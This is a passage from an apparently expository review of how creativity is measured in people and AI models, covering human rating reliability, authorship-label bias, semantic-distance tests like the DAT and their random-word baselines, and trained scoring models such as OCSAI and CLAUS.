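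The limit also complicates the common claim that a scorer agrees with people as well as people agree with one another. Suppose a scorer correlates at .60 with the five-judge average for novelty, while two single judges correlate at about .49. These figures aren't directly comparable, because an average is less noisy than one person's ratings. The fair comparison for the scorer's .60 is the correlation between one judge and the average of the other four, which by the same formula would be about .63. The scorer would therefore agree with the panel slightly less than a single judge does.

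Reaching the ceiling wouldn't prove that a scorer measures originality, either. Whatever the judges share counts as signal, including a preference for long answers, so a scorer that also favors long answers gets full credit for doing so.

### Tired judges and cheaper judges

Human rating is slow. Each judge in Hu and colleagues' study gave more than 10,000 scores, rating 5,061 ideas for both novelty and usefulness, in addition to pilot ratings of 80 ideas for each of the six problems. Judges were probably less careful with the last ideas than with the first.

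Some direct evidence suggests that judging tires people. When 1,054 people judged whether texts came from a person or a machine, their accuracy fell after about 30 texts in a row. But they made only 2,318 judgements, an average of just over two each, so very few can have judged 30. Identifying machine-written text is also a different task from rating creativity.

In Amabile's method, each judge rates the products in a different random order, so that tiredness doesn't affect the same products every time. Hu and colleagues gave all five judges the same random order. They mixed human and AI ideas together, so tiredness shouldn't favour either. But if all five judges grew harsher towards the end, the ICC would count some of that shared drift as agreement about the ideas.

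Researchers have tried to reduce the work of rating. Silvia and colleagues compared their detailed method with "snapshot scoring", in which a rater gives one score to a person's whole list of answers. Another option is to hire many raters online. Hass, Rivera and Silvia (2018), in *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking*, tested both methods with untrained workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. With enough raters and test items, the workers scored short answers reliably when they rated them one by one, but their snapshot scores were rarely reliable enough.

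### Experts and ordinary readers

The evidence that untrained people can judge poems and stories is weaker. In *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, Kaufman, Baer and Cole (2008) compared ten experts' ratings of 205 short poems with those of 106 non-experts. The experts agreed with one another much more than the non-experts did. The two groups' ratings correlated at only .22, so replacing the experts with volunteers would have changed the ranking of the poems.

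This matters for AI because experts and ordinary readers can disagree about whether humans or AI systems did better. In 2024 Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues asked ten creative writing experts to judge 48 stories with 14 pass-or-fail tests based on Torrance's four scores. Twelve stories came from *The New Yorker* and the rest from language models of 2023. The models' stories passed between a tenth and a third as many tests as the professionals' stories. The comparison was demanding because it measured models that are now several generations old against some of the best short fiction in print.

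Experts and non-experts also disagree when the human writers are ordinary people. Sixty people and 60 language models each wrote a story of about five sentences from three cue words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". Non-experts rated the models' stories as more creative than the people's. Experts tended to favor the people's stories, in line with automatic measures on which the models' stories were more complex in language but less novel and surprising.

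This may be because non-experts reward writing that is easy to follow. Readers of English poetry have rated AI poems above human ones, and one proposed explanation is that the AI poems were simpler and readers mistook the difficulty of the human poems for incoherence. Experts have read more and can tell a familiar technique from a new one. But they may also favor the conventions they were trained in, which would make them worse judges of what most people find creative.

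Experts' preference for human writing can depend on how the AI model was trained, though. In 2025 Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon had readers compare passages in the style of well-known authors without knowing the source. Graduate writing students strongly preferred human imitations to those of models that had only been given a prompt, while ordinary readers were divided. When the researchers further trained a model on an author's complete works, the writing students preferred the model's passages. Their earlier preference therefore applied to models that had only been prompted, and it can't support a general claim that experts prefer human writing to AI writing.

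### Knowing who wrote it

Judges also respond to what they believe about the author. The clearest way to measure this is to vary the real author and the stated author separately, as Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University did in a 2026 study in *Judgment and Decision Making*. The study used three stories by people and three versions that an AI system generated from them, as the Beijing newspaper 新京报 reported in *国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎* (2026).

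In the experiment described in *Bot or not*, the preprint of the study, each participant read one story by either a person or an AI system. The researchers told half of them that a person had written it and half that ChatGPT had, regardless of who had actually written it. Participants then rated the story's quality and how absorbing it was. The experiment had 1,498 participants in the preprint and 1,682 in the published study.

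The AI stories scored 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026). But people gave a story higher ratings if they thought a person had written it, and the highest ratings went to AI stories that the researchers had labeled as human-written. If all the labels had been honest, the researchers could not have separated the higher ratings for the AI text from the penalty for the AI label.

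The experiment is good evidence about labels but weaker evidence about AI creativity. The AI system started from a finished human story, so it didn't have to come up with a premise. Participants rated quality and absorption, and a conventional story can do well on both. The experiment also used only six stories, so its more than 1,600 readers give a precise estimate for those stories but can't show how others would fare.

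The label effect is well established. The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) describes an earlier study in which readers marked down stories labelled as AI, whoever had written them. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* covers 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, some of whom read poems and stories by ChatGPT and rated them for quality, creativity and enjoyment. People gave lower ratings when they learned that AI had written all or part of a text, and nothing the researchers tried reliably removed the penalty, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*.

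Researchers haven't settled whether people mark AI work down or mark human work up when they know its source. In *Human favoritism, not AI aversion* (2023), Zhang and Gosline concluded that knowing a person was involved raised ratings of advertising and other persuasive writing, while knowing that AI was involved did little to lower them. Either effect would bias a comparison of human and AI work in favor of the human work.

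An AI label seems to affect what people say about a story more than what they do. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 people a short story labelled as written by a human or by AI. Readers rated the story lower when it had the AI label, but they spent as long reading it and were willing to pay and work just as much to finish it. This complicates creativity research, which relies almost entirely on what people say.

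First-hand experience doesn't remove such expectations. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people work with one of six language models after reading a page that described it accurately or presented it as a stronger or weaker model. Before using the models, people rated those presented as stronger 5.46 out of 7 for intelligence and those presented as weaker 4.79. After three tasks the gap was smaller but still there, although the quality of the finished work depended only on which model people had used. People were rating an assistant rather than individual ideas, so the study bears only indirectly on creativity scores.

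### When style gives the author away

The obvious precaution is to hide the author, but this works only if judges can't guess who wrote the work. For short fiction, most readers can't. Only four in ten participants in the Villanova study correctly identified the chatbot's stories, according to The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026). The preprint found that people did no better than chance. Participants who said they knew a lot about AI did somewhat better, but those who said they knew a lot about fiction did not.

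Professional readers do little better on average, though individuals vary. *Can professional translators identify machine-generated text?* (2026) reports a test in which translators read three short stories in Italian, two by ChatGPT-4o and one by a person. About a sixth of them classified all three correctly, more than guessing would explain, and nearly as many misclassified all three.

In a blind study, a judge who correctly identifies the chatbot's story may mark it down, and one who mistakes it for the human story may score it higher, as people do with work they believe is human. Because wrong guesses can also affect scores, a panel that guesses authorship at chance level can still be biased.

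It can be easier to tell whether a person or an AI wrote a short answer than a story. If people type "cat playhouse" and a chatbot types a full sentence with a colon in it, a rater soon learns to tell them apart. To prevent this, Koivisto and Grassini limited the chatbots to three words and deleted "DIY" from their answers. A three-word limit suits the Alternate Uses Task (AUT) but would ruin an answer to a complicated problem.

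Hu and colleagues found a more general remedy in a May 2026 study. They compared teams of AI agents with 114 teams of three or six people on problems such as plastic waste, employees leaving a company, and an imaginary pandemic that spreads when people say "sorry". Human teams talked for up to 12 minutes and submitted one idea. The AI teams used models from 2025, mainly GPT-4.1 and o3.

GPT-4.1 first rewrote every idea, human and AI, in under 100 words. The researchers instructed it to use plain language and the third person, leave out invented brand names, needless jargon and traces of brainstorming, and add nothing new. Five trained judges then rated the mixed ideas for novelty and usefulness on a 10-point scale. The researchers rescaled both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and multiplied them to get a creativity score.

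The AI teams averaged 0.297 and the human teams 0.151, a gap of 1.5 standard deviations. Almost all of the gap came from novelty, where the AI teams scored 0.532 and the human teams 0.309. Their usefulness scores were nearly identical, at 0.583 and 0.569. This makes it less likely that the judges simply liked the AI teams' writing, because that should have raised both scores.

Rewriting the ideas also has drawbacks. GPT-4.1, which did the rewriting, was also one of the contestants, and it may have conveyed ideas from AI teams better than ideas a human team had developed in a 12-minute discussion. It was also told to keep short ideas at about their original length. If the human ideas were shorter, some of that difference remained after rewriting, and judges may have mistaken extra detail for novelty. Researchers can check this by comparing ideas of equal length, and they can test the blinding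 by asking judges to guess which kind of team each rewritten idea came from.

The remedy also works only where an idea can be separated from its wording, as with a plan to reduce plastic waste. Paraphrasing a poem changes it, so anyone comparing human and AI poems has to let the judges see the style and accept that some of them will guess the source.

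## The case for semantic distance, and the random-word objection

Human judges cost money, get tired and sometimes guess which answers came from a chatbot. A program that measures semantic distance avoids these problems and gives the same answer the same score whoever wrote it. Semantic distance may have little to do with creativity, though. The argument that the two are related starts with a theory from 1962.

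### Why distance might track originality

In that year Sarnoff Mednick, co-author of the RAT, proposed that creative thinking means connecting ideas that are only remotely associated. Most people who hear "table" think of "chair". Mednick thought that less creative people have a few strong, stereotyped associations like this, while creative people have many associations of similar strength and so reach the remote ones more easily. If he was right, a remote answer is evidence of creativity.

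Benedek and Neubauer (2013), in *Revisiting Mednick's Model on Creativity-Related Differences in Associative Hierarchies*, tested this account on 150 students, who had a minute to write down everything that came to mind after words such as "street" and "lion". The more creative students came up with more associations and more unusual ones, but their associations were organised much like everyone else's. Using semantic distance to score originality is compatible with that result, because it assumes only that original ideas join remote concepts, however a person's associations are organised.

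The computer estimates how remote two words are from the way they are used in ordinary text. In an example from Beaty, Johnson and colleagues (2022), *Semantic Distance and the Alternate Uses Task*, "pen" and "paper" tend to turn up in the same contexts, so their embeddings point in similar directions and the distance between them is small. The distance between "pen" and "boat" is larger because they tend to turn up in different contexts. Early studies used latent semantic analysis, which counts the words that occur together in a collection of documents, in one case about 37,000 school textbooks and literary texts. Newer methods include GloVe, which also uses counts but over billions of words, and word2vec, which trains a small neural network to predict words from their neighbours.

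Semantic distance tests have large practical advantages. In *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) gave the DAT and three other tests to 55 language models for about $150 in usage charges and did the scoring on a laptop. By contrast, each of the five judges in Hu and colleagues' study had to give more than 10,000 scores.

Semantic distance also doesn't depend on who else took the test. Olson and colleagues point out that using a paper clip to change the SIM card in a phone was a rare answer a decade earlier but had since become one of the most common. Its rarity score therefore depends on the year and the sample, whereas any laboratory that uses the same words and embeddings will get the same semantic distance.

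### Two ways to compute it

On the AUT, the program measures the distance between the object and the answer. For example, the distance between "shovel" and throwing tennis balls for a dog is .63.

An answer like that has several words, and the program has to combine their embeddings into one. It can add the embeddings together or multiply them number by number, but both methods ignore word order. Olson and colleagues note that using a pen to "break a record" is more original than using it to "record a break", but the two get the same distance. The number of words also affects the distance, and researchers have tried to fix this with variants such as the "maximum associative distance" of *A mad method to assess idea novelty*.

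The DAT avoids the problem by asking for single words. The program takes the first seven valid nouns, which form 21 pairs, and averages the distances:

DAT = (100 / 21) × the sum, over all 21 pairs, of (1 − cosine of the pair)

Suppose a list has only three words, "cat", "dog" and "thimble", and the cosine is .80 for cat and dog, .10 for cat and thimble, and .05 for dog and thimble. The distances are .20, .90 and .95, which average .683, so the score is 68.3. If the person had instead of "dog" written a word whose cosine with "cat" was .10, and the other cosines were the same, the score would have been 91.7. One close pair lowers the score less in a real list of seven words, where the same change would add about 3.3 points.

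Olson and colleagues give 200 as the theoretical maximum, which would need every pair of word embeddings to point in opposite directions. That is possible for two words but not for seven. If the seven embeddings are scaled to length 1 and added, the squared length of the result is 7 plus twice the sum of the 21 pairwise cosines. A squared length can't be negative, so the cosines must add up to at least −3.5, an average of −1/6 per pair, and no list can score above 116.7. In practice almost nobody passes 100, the score of a list whose words are, on average, unrelated. A very high DAT score means only that the words are unrelated.

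### The evidence from people

The evidence for the DAT is mostly its correlation with AUT originality, which ranged from .50 in Olson and colleagues' hand-picked group to .13 in the study with only two AUT answers per person. The DAT predicted flexibility about as well, with a correlation of .51 in the hand-picked group and about .35 without that selection.

People with high DAT scores also did somewhat better on the Bridge-the-Associative-Gap Task, which calls for a fitting answer. A person sees two words, such as "giraffe" and "scarf", and has to find a third that relates to both, such as "neck". Judges' ratings of how appropriate the third word was correlated with DAT scores at .34 in the hand-picked group and at about .22 in the unselected ones. So although the DAT gives no credit for appropriateness, high scorers are not simply people who write nonsense.

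*Automating creativity assessment with SemDis* (2020) compared semantic distance with human ratings of AUT answers from three groups of students and other adults. Beaty and Johnson combined five sets of embeddings and multiplied the embeddings of the words in each answer. The correlations were .91 among 171 people who listed uses for a box and a rope, .75 among 142 people with the same objects, and .45 among 133 people who listed uses only for a brick. When they added the embeddings instead of multiplying them, the correlation in the first group was −.37, mainly because adding lowers the distance of long answers and the raters liked long answers.

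The correlation of .91 is weaker evidence for replacing human raters than it may seem, because it compares people rather than individual answers. It is also an estimate of what the correlation would be without the noise that comes from particular raters, objects and embeddings. The raw correlations in that group, between one rater's scores and one set of embeddings for the same object, ran from .21 to .57. The correction works roughly by dividing the raw correlation by the ceiling described earlier. If two measures each have a reliability of .60, a raw correlation of .50 becomes .50 / .60, or about .83.

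Correlations are usually lower per answer than per person. A distance score might overrate "telephone the moon" as a use for a fork and underrate a clever use in the kitchen. Such errors partly cancel over ten answers from one person, but not when a researcher wants to know which of two answers is better. On the AUT, the only ratings that Beaty and Johnson compare with distance answer by answer are people's ratings of their own ideas, which tended to be higher when the distance was greater.

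Dumas, Organisciak and Doherty made a similar comparison in 2021 using several sets of embeddings. According to Beaty and Johnson, distance correlated strongly with the human ratings, particularly with GloVe. But Openscoring, which offers this method to researchers on its *Semantic Scoring* page, now recommends the scoring model OCSAI for most purposes because it agrees more closely with raters.

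Beaty and Johnson also found that human ratings usually correlated more strongly than semantic distance with other signs of creativity. In their first group, the ratings correlated at .49 with the quality of metaphors that participants made up and at .43 with their creative hobbies and achievements. For semantic distance, the correlations were .41 and .21.

Their most telling result comes from a different task, in which people saw a noun and replied with a verb. Raters judged each verb for novelty, appropriateness and creativity. The table shows how these ratings correlated with distance, per person:

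| Rating | First group (62 people) | Second group (56 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | .73 | .95 |
| Creativity | .49 | .73 |
| Appropriateness | −.81 | −.93 |

In these data, semantic distance measures novelty very well and creativity fairly well, but it is strongly negatively related to appropriateness. Heinen and Johnson, who collected the data, asked participants for common, creative or random verbs. Distances were smallest for common verbs, larger for creative verbs and largest for random ones. Beaty and Johnson accordingly call distance a novelty metric, warn that anyone can "hack" an AUT score by answering with random words, and tell researchers to screen out nonsense answers before scoring.

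### Random words beat every model

Screening works when a person has filled in a form badly, but Nakajima and colleagues showed that the problem is worse when researchers use semantic distance to compare machines. They gave the DAT to 15 language models released between 2022 and 2025, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and collected 500 lists from each model at each of up to three temperatures. For comparison, they wrote a program that drew ten nouns at random from WordNet, a large database of English words, and ran it 500 times. No model scored higher than the program at any temperature. Chen and Ding had already found in 2023 that random nouns generally outscored GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

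The DAT formula measures only how unrelated the words are. Ten nouns picked at random from a dictionary usually have nothing to do with one another, so they tend to score high.

Nakajima and colleagues also asked the models for ten words that would maximise the DAT score, and most scored higher than they had with the normal instructions. I would not expect a person who had never heard of the test to do this, but the models' training data probably included descriptions of it.

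Schapiro and colleagues wrote a greedy algorithm that starts with a random noun from a list of about 42,000, then repeatedly adds the noun with the lowest average cosine similarity to the words already chosen, until it has a full list. It averaged 94.1 over 120 runs, with hardly any variation, compared with 81.1 for the 55 language models and 78.4 for people. The gap between the algorithm and people is only approximate, because the human score uses GloVe alone, while the other two are averages over three sets of embeddings. Olson and colleagues published scores but not word lists, so the human lists could not be rescored. The algorithm and the models were scored on the same scale, and the gap between them is more than four times the spread among the models' lists.

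These baselines had an advantage that the critics say little about. The DAT's instructions forbid technical terms because rare words can inflate the score. The models were given this rule, but the random program could draw any single-word common noun in WordNet, including many obscure ones. The prompt that asked the models to maximise their score also left out the rule, so some of their improvement may come from rarer words. A fairer program would draw from nouns that ordinary participants use. It would probably score lower and might not beat every model.

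The score-maximising result is also the weaker of the two because people give more creative answers when researchers tell them to be creative, and nobody concludes from this that the tests are invalid. It is much harder to explain away a program with no ideas getting the highest scores.

### People don't answer at random

A good reply is that a test can be valid for people even if a trivial program does very well on it, because people don't answer the way the program does. Validity applies to the interpretation of a score, and the interpretation here is about human minds. Schapiro and colleagues mention the digit span test, which asks people to repeat back strings of digits. It helps to measure intelligence in people, but giving it to a computer would be pointless, since memory for digits isn't what limits a computer.

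The reply assumes that people take the test as intended, and some don't. Olson and colleagues asked their first group of 141 students how they had chosen their words. Only 57 seemed to have followed the instructions without using some strategy, such as naming objects in the room, which backfires because nearby objects tend to be related. These 57 are the hand-picked group, whose DAT scores agreed more closely with AUT originality than the whole group's did. Part of that difference could be chance in such a small sample, but it fits the idea that the score is more valid when people search their own memories. People can also answer randomly, as Heinen and Johnson's participants did when asked for random verbs. Someone taking the DAT alone at home could even use a random word generator, and the score would not reveal it.

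High scores may not reflect creativity alone, even when people answer honestly. Olson and colleagues say the scores could partly reflect overinclusive thinking (a tendency to let in ideas that don't belong) or schizotypy (a set of personality traits that resemble mild symptoms of schizophrenia).

So the reply mostly supports the DAT as a test for people. It doesn't support using the DAT to compare people with chatbots, and arguably weakens that comparison. If the score means something in people because they have to push aside obvious associations, someone needs to show that a language model does something similar. Schapiro and colleagues list three ways a model could get a high score: it could have memorised a list of distant words, have something like the greedy algorithm in its weights, or have a general ability to make remote associations. They expect only the last to carry over to creative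 work, but the score looks the same in all three cases.

But Nakajima and colleagues go too far when they say that the baselines invalidate the DAT for language models. The random program shows that a high score doesn't require creativity, but it doesn't show that the models picked words at random, and their lower scores suggest, if anything, that they didn't. The DAT could still be useful for comparing models if those with higher scores also produced better creative work, and Schapiro and colleagues found that they did for some kinds of writing. That wouldn't justify saying that GPT-4 is more creative than 72% of people, because the evidence linking DAT scores to creativity comes from separate studies of people and models, and nothing shows that the same score means the same thing for both.

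### A cue word to keep the list relevant

Nakajima and colleagues' solution is the **Conditional DAT**, in which a model is given a cue word and must name ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible but still associated with the cue. For "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash's list began with "fragmentation", "diversity", "harmony" and "whole". Each model did this for 539 cue words.

The program computes two numbers from the first seven valid words. Novelty is the ordinary DAT score of the list. Appropriateness is

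100 × (1 + the average cosine between the cue and each word)

so a list that has nothing to do with the cue gets about 100, and a more relevant one gets more. To count at all, a model's appropriateness must be higher than that of nouns drawn at random, by a margin that chance would produce less than once in a thousand times. The researchers then rank the models that pass by novelty alone. Random nouns can't pass, so the program that won the DAT is out.

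All 15 models passed at every temperature they were tested at. Small, fast models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash generally had the highest novelty. The larger models stayed closer to the cue and gave less varied lists. No model was best on both counts.

Some of this trade-off follows from geometry. If every word in a list has a cosine of .5 with the cue and the words have nothing else in common, any two of them have a cosine of .5 × .5 = .25 with each other, and the novelty of the list is 75. If the cosine with the cue rises to .7, the novelty falls to 51. A model that chooses words closer to the cue will therefore usually score lower on novelty, however inventive it is.

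Nakajima and colleagues suspect that training models to be helpful and safe also pushes them towards predictable answers. This fits their finding that raising the temperature increased novelty in several of the small models but barely changed it in Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout. The researchers call this explanation a hypothesis because the models also differ in size, design and training text.

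The threshold seems to me the weak point, because it asks only that a model do better than chance. Take the list with cosines of .5 and .25 again, and replace three of its seven words with random nouns that have no relation to anything:

| List | Novelty | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Seven words related to the cue | 75.0 | 150.0 |
| Four related words and three random ones | 92.9 | 128.6 |
| Seven random words | 100.0 | 100.0 |

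A model that always produced the second kind of list would pass easily and then outrank a model that followed the instructions perfectly. The small models may therefore have succeeded because they are more inventive, or only because they drift from the cue more often. Nakajima and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows where the minimum should be, and they recommend publishing both numbers along with the ranking.

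They also asked 11 people to do the task, which produced 99 usable lists. The small models came closer to these people in novelty, while many of the large ones stuck to the cue more closely than people did. This gives some support to the idea that the small models strike a more human balance. However, the 11 were the researchers' friends and colleagues, all had at least a master's degree, and nine were native Dutch speakers working in English.

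### The choice of embeddings and objects

Every number in these studies depends on the embeddings used to compute it. Olson and colleagues used GloVe embeddings built from billions of web pages. A word's GloVe embedding partly reflects how common the word is, so a list of unusual nouns can score higher just because the words are rare.

Nakajima and colleagues therefore switched to Sentence-BERT, a newer language model that builds the embedding of a rare word from smaller pieces. To check the effect, they measured how rare each model's words were in a standard collection of English texts. Rarity raised the Sentence-BERT scores significantly less than the GloVe scores. The two methods ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of .73, but some models could still change places. The result about random nouns doesn't depend on the switch, since Chen and Ding had found much the same with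 GloVe.

GloVe, Sentence-BERT and fastText ranked the models in nearly the same order on the Conditional DAT, with rank correlations from .87 to .96. Plain BERT, an older relative of Sentence-BERT, ranked them in an order not significantly related to any of the others, so a researcher who used only BERT would have reported different top models. BERT's embeddings bunch together in a few directions, which makes the cosine between two of them a weaker measure of how similar their meanings are.

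Scores from different embeddings can't be compared either. *Optimally sequencing semantic search predicts creativity* scores people's DAT lists with word2vec, so its averages can't be compared with Olson and colleagues' average of 78. Exact replication requires using the same embeddings and cleaning the answers in the same way.

The choice of object also matters on the AUT. Beaty and colleagues had 175 people think of one creative use for each of 23 objects, drawn from a pool of 46, and looked for objects whose distance scores correlated with one another. They found 13: belt, brick, broom, bucket, candle, clock, comb, knife, lamp, pencil, pillow, purse and sock. They advise against compound names such as "guitar string" and recommend using as many objects as time allows. Hubert and colleagues, who relied on distance alone to compare GPT-4 with people, used only a fork and a rope for the AUT.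 Neither is among the 13, though objects not on the list may still work.

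## The case for models trained to score originality

Human raters notice whether an answer makes sense, which a distance formula doesn't measure. A scoring model trained on their ratings can learn whatever the raters rewarded, including qualities that nobody has managed to put into a formula, and it can grade thousands of answers in an afternoon. People who favour this approach accept human judgement as the standard and want a cheaper way to approximate it.

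### How a scoring model learns

Developers start with a language model that has already been trained on a very large amount of text, so it contains a good deal of information about objects such as forks and what people do with them. They then **fine-tune** the model, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples. Each example consists of an object, an answer and the average rating that human judges gave the answer.

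Suppose one of the examples is "comb a doll's hair" as a use for a fork, with an average rating of 3.0. The model receives the object and the answer and outputs 3.8. A training program calculates the error, commonly by squaring the difference (0.8² = 0.64), and adjusts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that reduces it. The model might then output 3.7 for the same example. The program repeats this for every example, often several times. It uses no definition of originality, so the model only gets better at predicting the raters' scores.

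Developers hold some rated answers back from training and compare the model's scores for these with the human ratings. Otherwise a model that had memorised the ratings would look perfect. The easiest check uses new answers about the same objects, from the same study and the same raters. It is harder to score answers about an object that never appeared in training, and harder still to match raters in another laboratory who followed different instructions.

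### The main scoring models

Peter Organisciak and colleagues made **OCSAI** by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3 on 27,217 AUT answers from nine datasets. Domanti and colleagues report that its scores correlated with human ratings at up to .81, compared with .20 for semantic distance. OCSAI has since moved to GPT-4o mini, so the .81 is for an earlier version than the one used in recent studies.

**CLAUS** scores AUT answers in ten languages. Patterson, Pronchick and colleagues (*CAP*, 2025) trained and tested it on 136,621 rated answers. It is built on XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model much smaller and older than the ones behind today's chatbots. On answers it wasn't trained on, its scores correlate with raters' scores at .65 to .77, depending on the language. An updated version of semantic distance that takes context into account correlates at .23 to .52.

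CLAUS is part of the Creativity Assessment Platform (CAP), a free website run from Pennsylvania State University. A teacher or researcher can pick tasks there, send a link to participants and get scores back without writing any code. When the platform opened it had five scoring models, one for each task:

| Model | What it scores | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| CLAUS | AUT answers | .65 to .77 |
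| MAoSS | Short stories built around three given words | .73 to .86 |
| AuDrA | Drawings that complete an unfinished shape | .81 |
| AIDE | Solutions to design problems | .78 for creativity, .63 for effectiveness |
| SCTT-AI | Scientific questions, hypotheses and experiments | .72 |

Users can't add their own objects, because the platform's developers want it to score only the kind of answers the models were trained on. A model for a new task needs thousands of freshly rated answers. AIDE is the only one of the five that scores effectiveness separately, and it predicts effectiveness less well than creativity. The others give one number, so a user can't tell whether an answer scored badly because it was ordinary or unworkable.

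The site also offers **CPS-AI**, which scores solutions to written problems separately for originality and quality. According to the Creativity Assessment Platform's *Assessment of Creative Problem Solving*, it works only in English, though it should work on answers translated into English with Google Translate. Patterson and colleagues list the study behind it among those that found correlations above .8 with human ratings.

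Results like these are the basis for the claim in *The creative psychometric item generator* (2024) that such models often match or surpass the agreement between human raters. That comparison overstates how well the models do if it compares their agreement with a whole panel to the agreement between two single raters. Most of the high correlations also come from the easier kinds of check.

### A harder test, with an untrained judge for comparison

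In *Scoring German Alternate Uses Items Applying Large Language Models*, Saretzki, Knopf and colleagues (2025) pooled 49,391 German answers that 2,320 people had given about 15 objects in eight studies by five research groups. They scored the answers with OCSAI, CLAUS and GPT-4. They used GPT-4 as an LLM judge, telling it that a creative idea is both novel and effective, explaining each word with a few adjectives, and asking for a rating from 10 to 50.

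| Scorer | Trained on AUT ratings | Correlation with human raters | Range across the eight studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCSAI | Yes | .66 | .52 to .79 |
| GPT-4 | No | .55 | .34 to .70 |
| CLAUS | Yes | .46 | .36 to .51 |

All three beat the .41 that earlier research had found for semantic distance on German answers, though CLAUS did so only narrowly. GPT-4 was given only a short definition, yet it did better than CLAUS, which had been tuned on more than a hundred thousand ratings. This is probably because GPT-4 is a far larger model, and OCSAI probably came first because it combined a strong base model with training. GPT-4 is now old, and Saretzki and colleagues, who collected its ratings in late 2024, expect newer general models to narrow the gap further.

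CLAUS's .46 is also well below the .65 to .77 that its developers report, although German is one of its ten languages. Translating the answers into English first made little difference (.47). Raters and instructions change from study to study, and the correlations depended heavily on the object and the study. OCSAI reached .91 for a brick in one study and only .43 for car tires in another. From this spread, Saretzki and colleagues estimate that OCSAI's correlation in a future study would probably fall between .48 and .84. A researcher using OCSAI on a new sample can't assume .81, or even .66, and would do well to check it against human ratings of a few hundred answers.

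Noise in the human ratings doesn't explain the shortfall. The raters' averages had reliabilities of .79 to .90 in the eight studies, so a perfect scorer should correlate with them at .89 to .95.

OCSAI does better when judged against a single rater than against a whole panel. In the five of the eight studies that had at least three raters, Saretzki and colleagues checked how closely each rater, human or model, agreed with the combined judgement. OCSAI ranked first in two of these studies and last in one. GPT-4 ranked last in one and in the middle in the others, while CLAUS ranked last in four. Saretzki and colleagues conclude that a model can replace a single human rater but not a panel, which seems about right for OCSAI and GPT-4.

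OCSAI writes its scores as text, and 38% of its scores for the German answers were exactly 2.3. It also gave consistently lower ratings to answers about bricks and knives, perhaps because of its training data. GPT-4 mostly used six values on a scale from 10 to 50. Its ratings could also change with the date and with how many answers it received at once, so the researchers sent each answer separately, which took more time and money. Companies can change a commercial model without notice, and then nobody can reproduce the scores.

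### Answers written by machines

OCSAI and CLAUS were trained only on answers from humans, and the German comparison also used only human answers. That is fine for scoring schoolchildren, but it is a problem when researchers use the same models to compare the originality of people and chatbots, as Haase and Hanel did with GPT-4's answers. Patterson and colleagues warn of a "(substantial) risk" that machine-written language differs from the language their models trained on. They call the models' accuracy on machine-written language an open question and say they may have to retrain the models.

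The evidence so far suggests that the risk is real. In Domanti and colleagues' data, OCSAI's scores for the students' answers correlated at .59 with those of two trained raters. Adding ChatGPT-4o's answers lowered the correlation to .28. Part of the drop may have occurred because the raters gave 94% of all answers a 2, which left little variation for any scorer to track. But OCSAI also scored ChatGPT's answers above those of the more creative half of the students, while the raters scored them below.

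In *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots*, Moon, Johnson and colleagues (2026) pooled answers by people and by GPT-5 mini and measured how far each one fell outside the clusters that the pool formed. For example, most uses for a brick involve building something or weighing something down, so grinding it up to make dye falls far outside. Among people's answers, the standardised slope between this distance and the CLAUS score was .45, meaning that an answer one standard deviation further out scored .45 standard deviations higher on average. Among GPT-5 mini's answers, the slope was −.11. Similarly, on written problems scored by CPS-AI, the slope was .54 for people and .11 for the model.

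High CLAUS scores go with unusual ideas in answers written by people, but apparently not in answers written by models. If this finding holds up, CLAUS lacks measurement invariance, and its scores can't show whether people or models are more original. Moon and colleagues had no human ratings of the models' answers, so they can't tell which scores were wrong. An answer may also be clever without being very different from the others.

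### Correcting for lenient judges

LLM judges differ in how leniently they score, as human judges do. When each judge scores only some of the answers, an answer may get a high average only because two lenient judges scored it.

In 2019 the psychologists Nils Myszkowski and Martin Storme proposed **Judge Response Theory** as a way to deal with such differences. It borrows from the statistics of exams, where a hard question tells an examiner something different from an easy one, and treats each judge like a question. The chance that a judge gives an idea a 4 or more, for example, is

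P(4 or more) = σ(α × (θ − β)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x).

Here θ is the quality of the idea, with 0 as average. β is the judge's severity, the quality at which an idea has a 50% chance of getting a 4. α is how sharply the judge separates better ideas from worse ones. An idea half a point above β has an 82% chance of getting a 4 if α = 3, but only a 54% chance if α = 0.3.

*AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to three LLM judges. It is a collection of 78 creativity tests for AI systems, and LLM judges score 24 of them. Each of 92,080 answers received ratings from two of the three judges. The average severity was −0.90 for GPT-4.1 mini, −0.46 for Grok 4.1 Fast and 0.04 for Gemini 3 Flash. If those were the thresholds for a 4 and α were 1 for all three, an average idea would have a 71% chance of a 4 from GPT-4.1 mini, 61% from Grok and 49% from Gemini. A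 4 from Gemini is therefore better evidence of a good idea than a 4 from either of the others. The statistical program estimates every θ, α and β together from all the ratings, and the θ values become the corrected scores.

The correction changed little in this case. Corrected and raw scores of individual answers correlated at .97, and the model rankings based on them correlated at .95. The correction would matter more with fewer answers per model or with judges whose scores differed more. *AI Powered Scoring for Creative Thinking* (2026) recommends a related method, the many-facet Rasch model, for scoring creativity tests in international school surveys, where bias and comparisons between cultures are still unsolved problems.

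Neither method can detect a bias that all the judges share. Suppose all three rate machine-like answers as if their quality were higher by δ. The formula then becomes σ(α × ((θ + δ) − β)), and the program estimates the quality of every such answer as θ + δ instead of θ. More ratings from the same judges would not reveal the mistake.

### A judge trained by other judges

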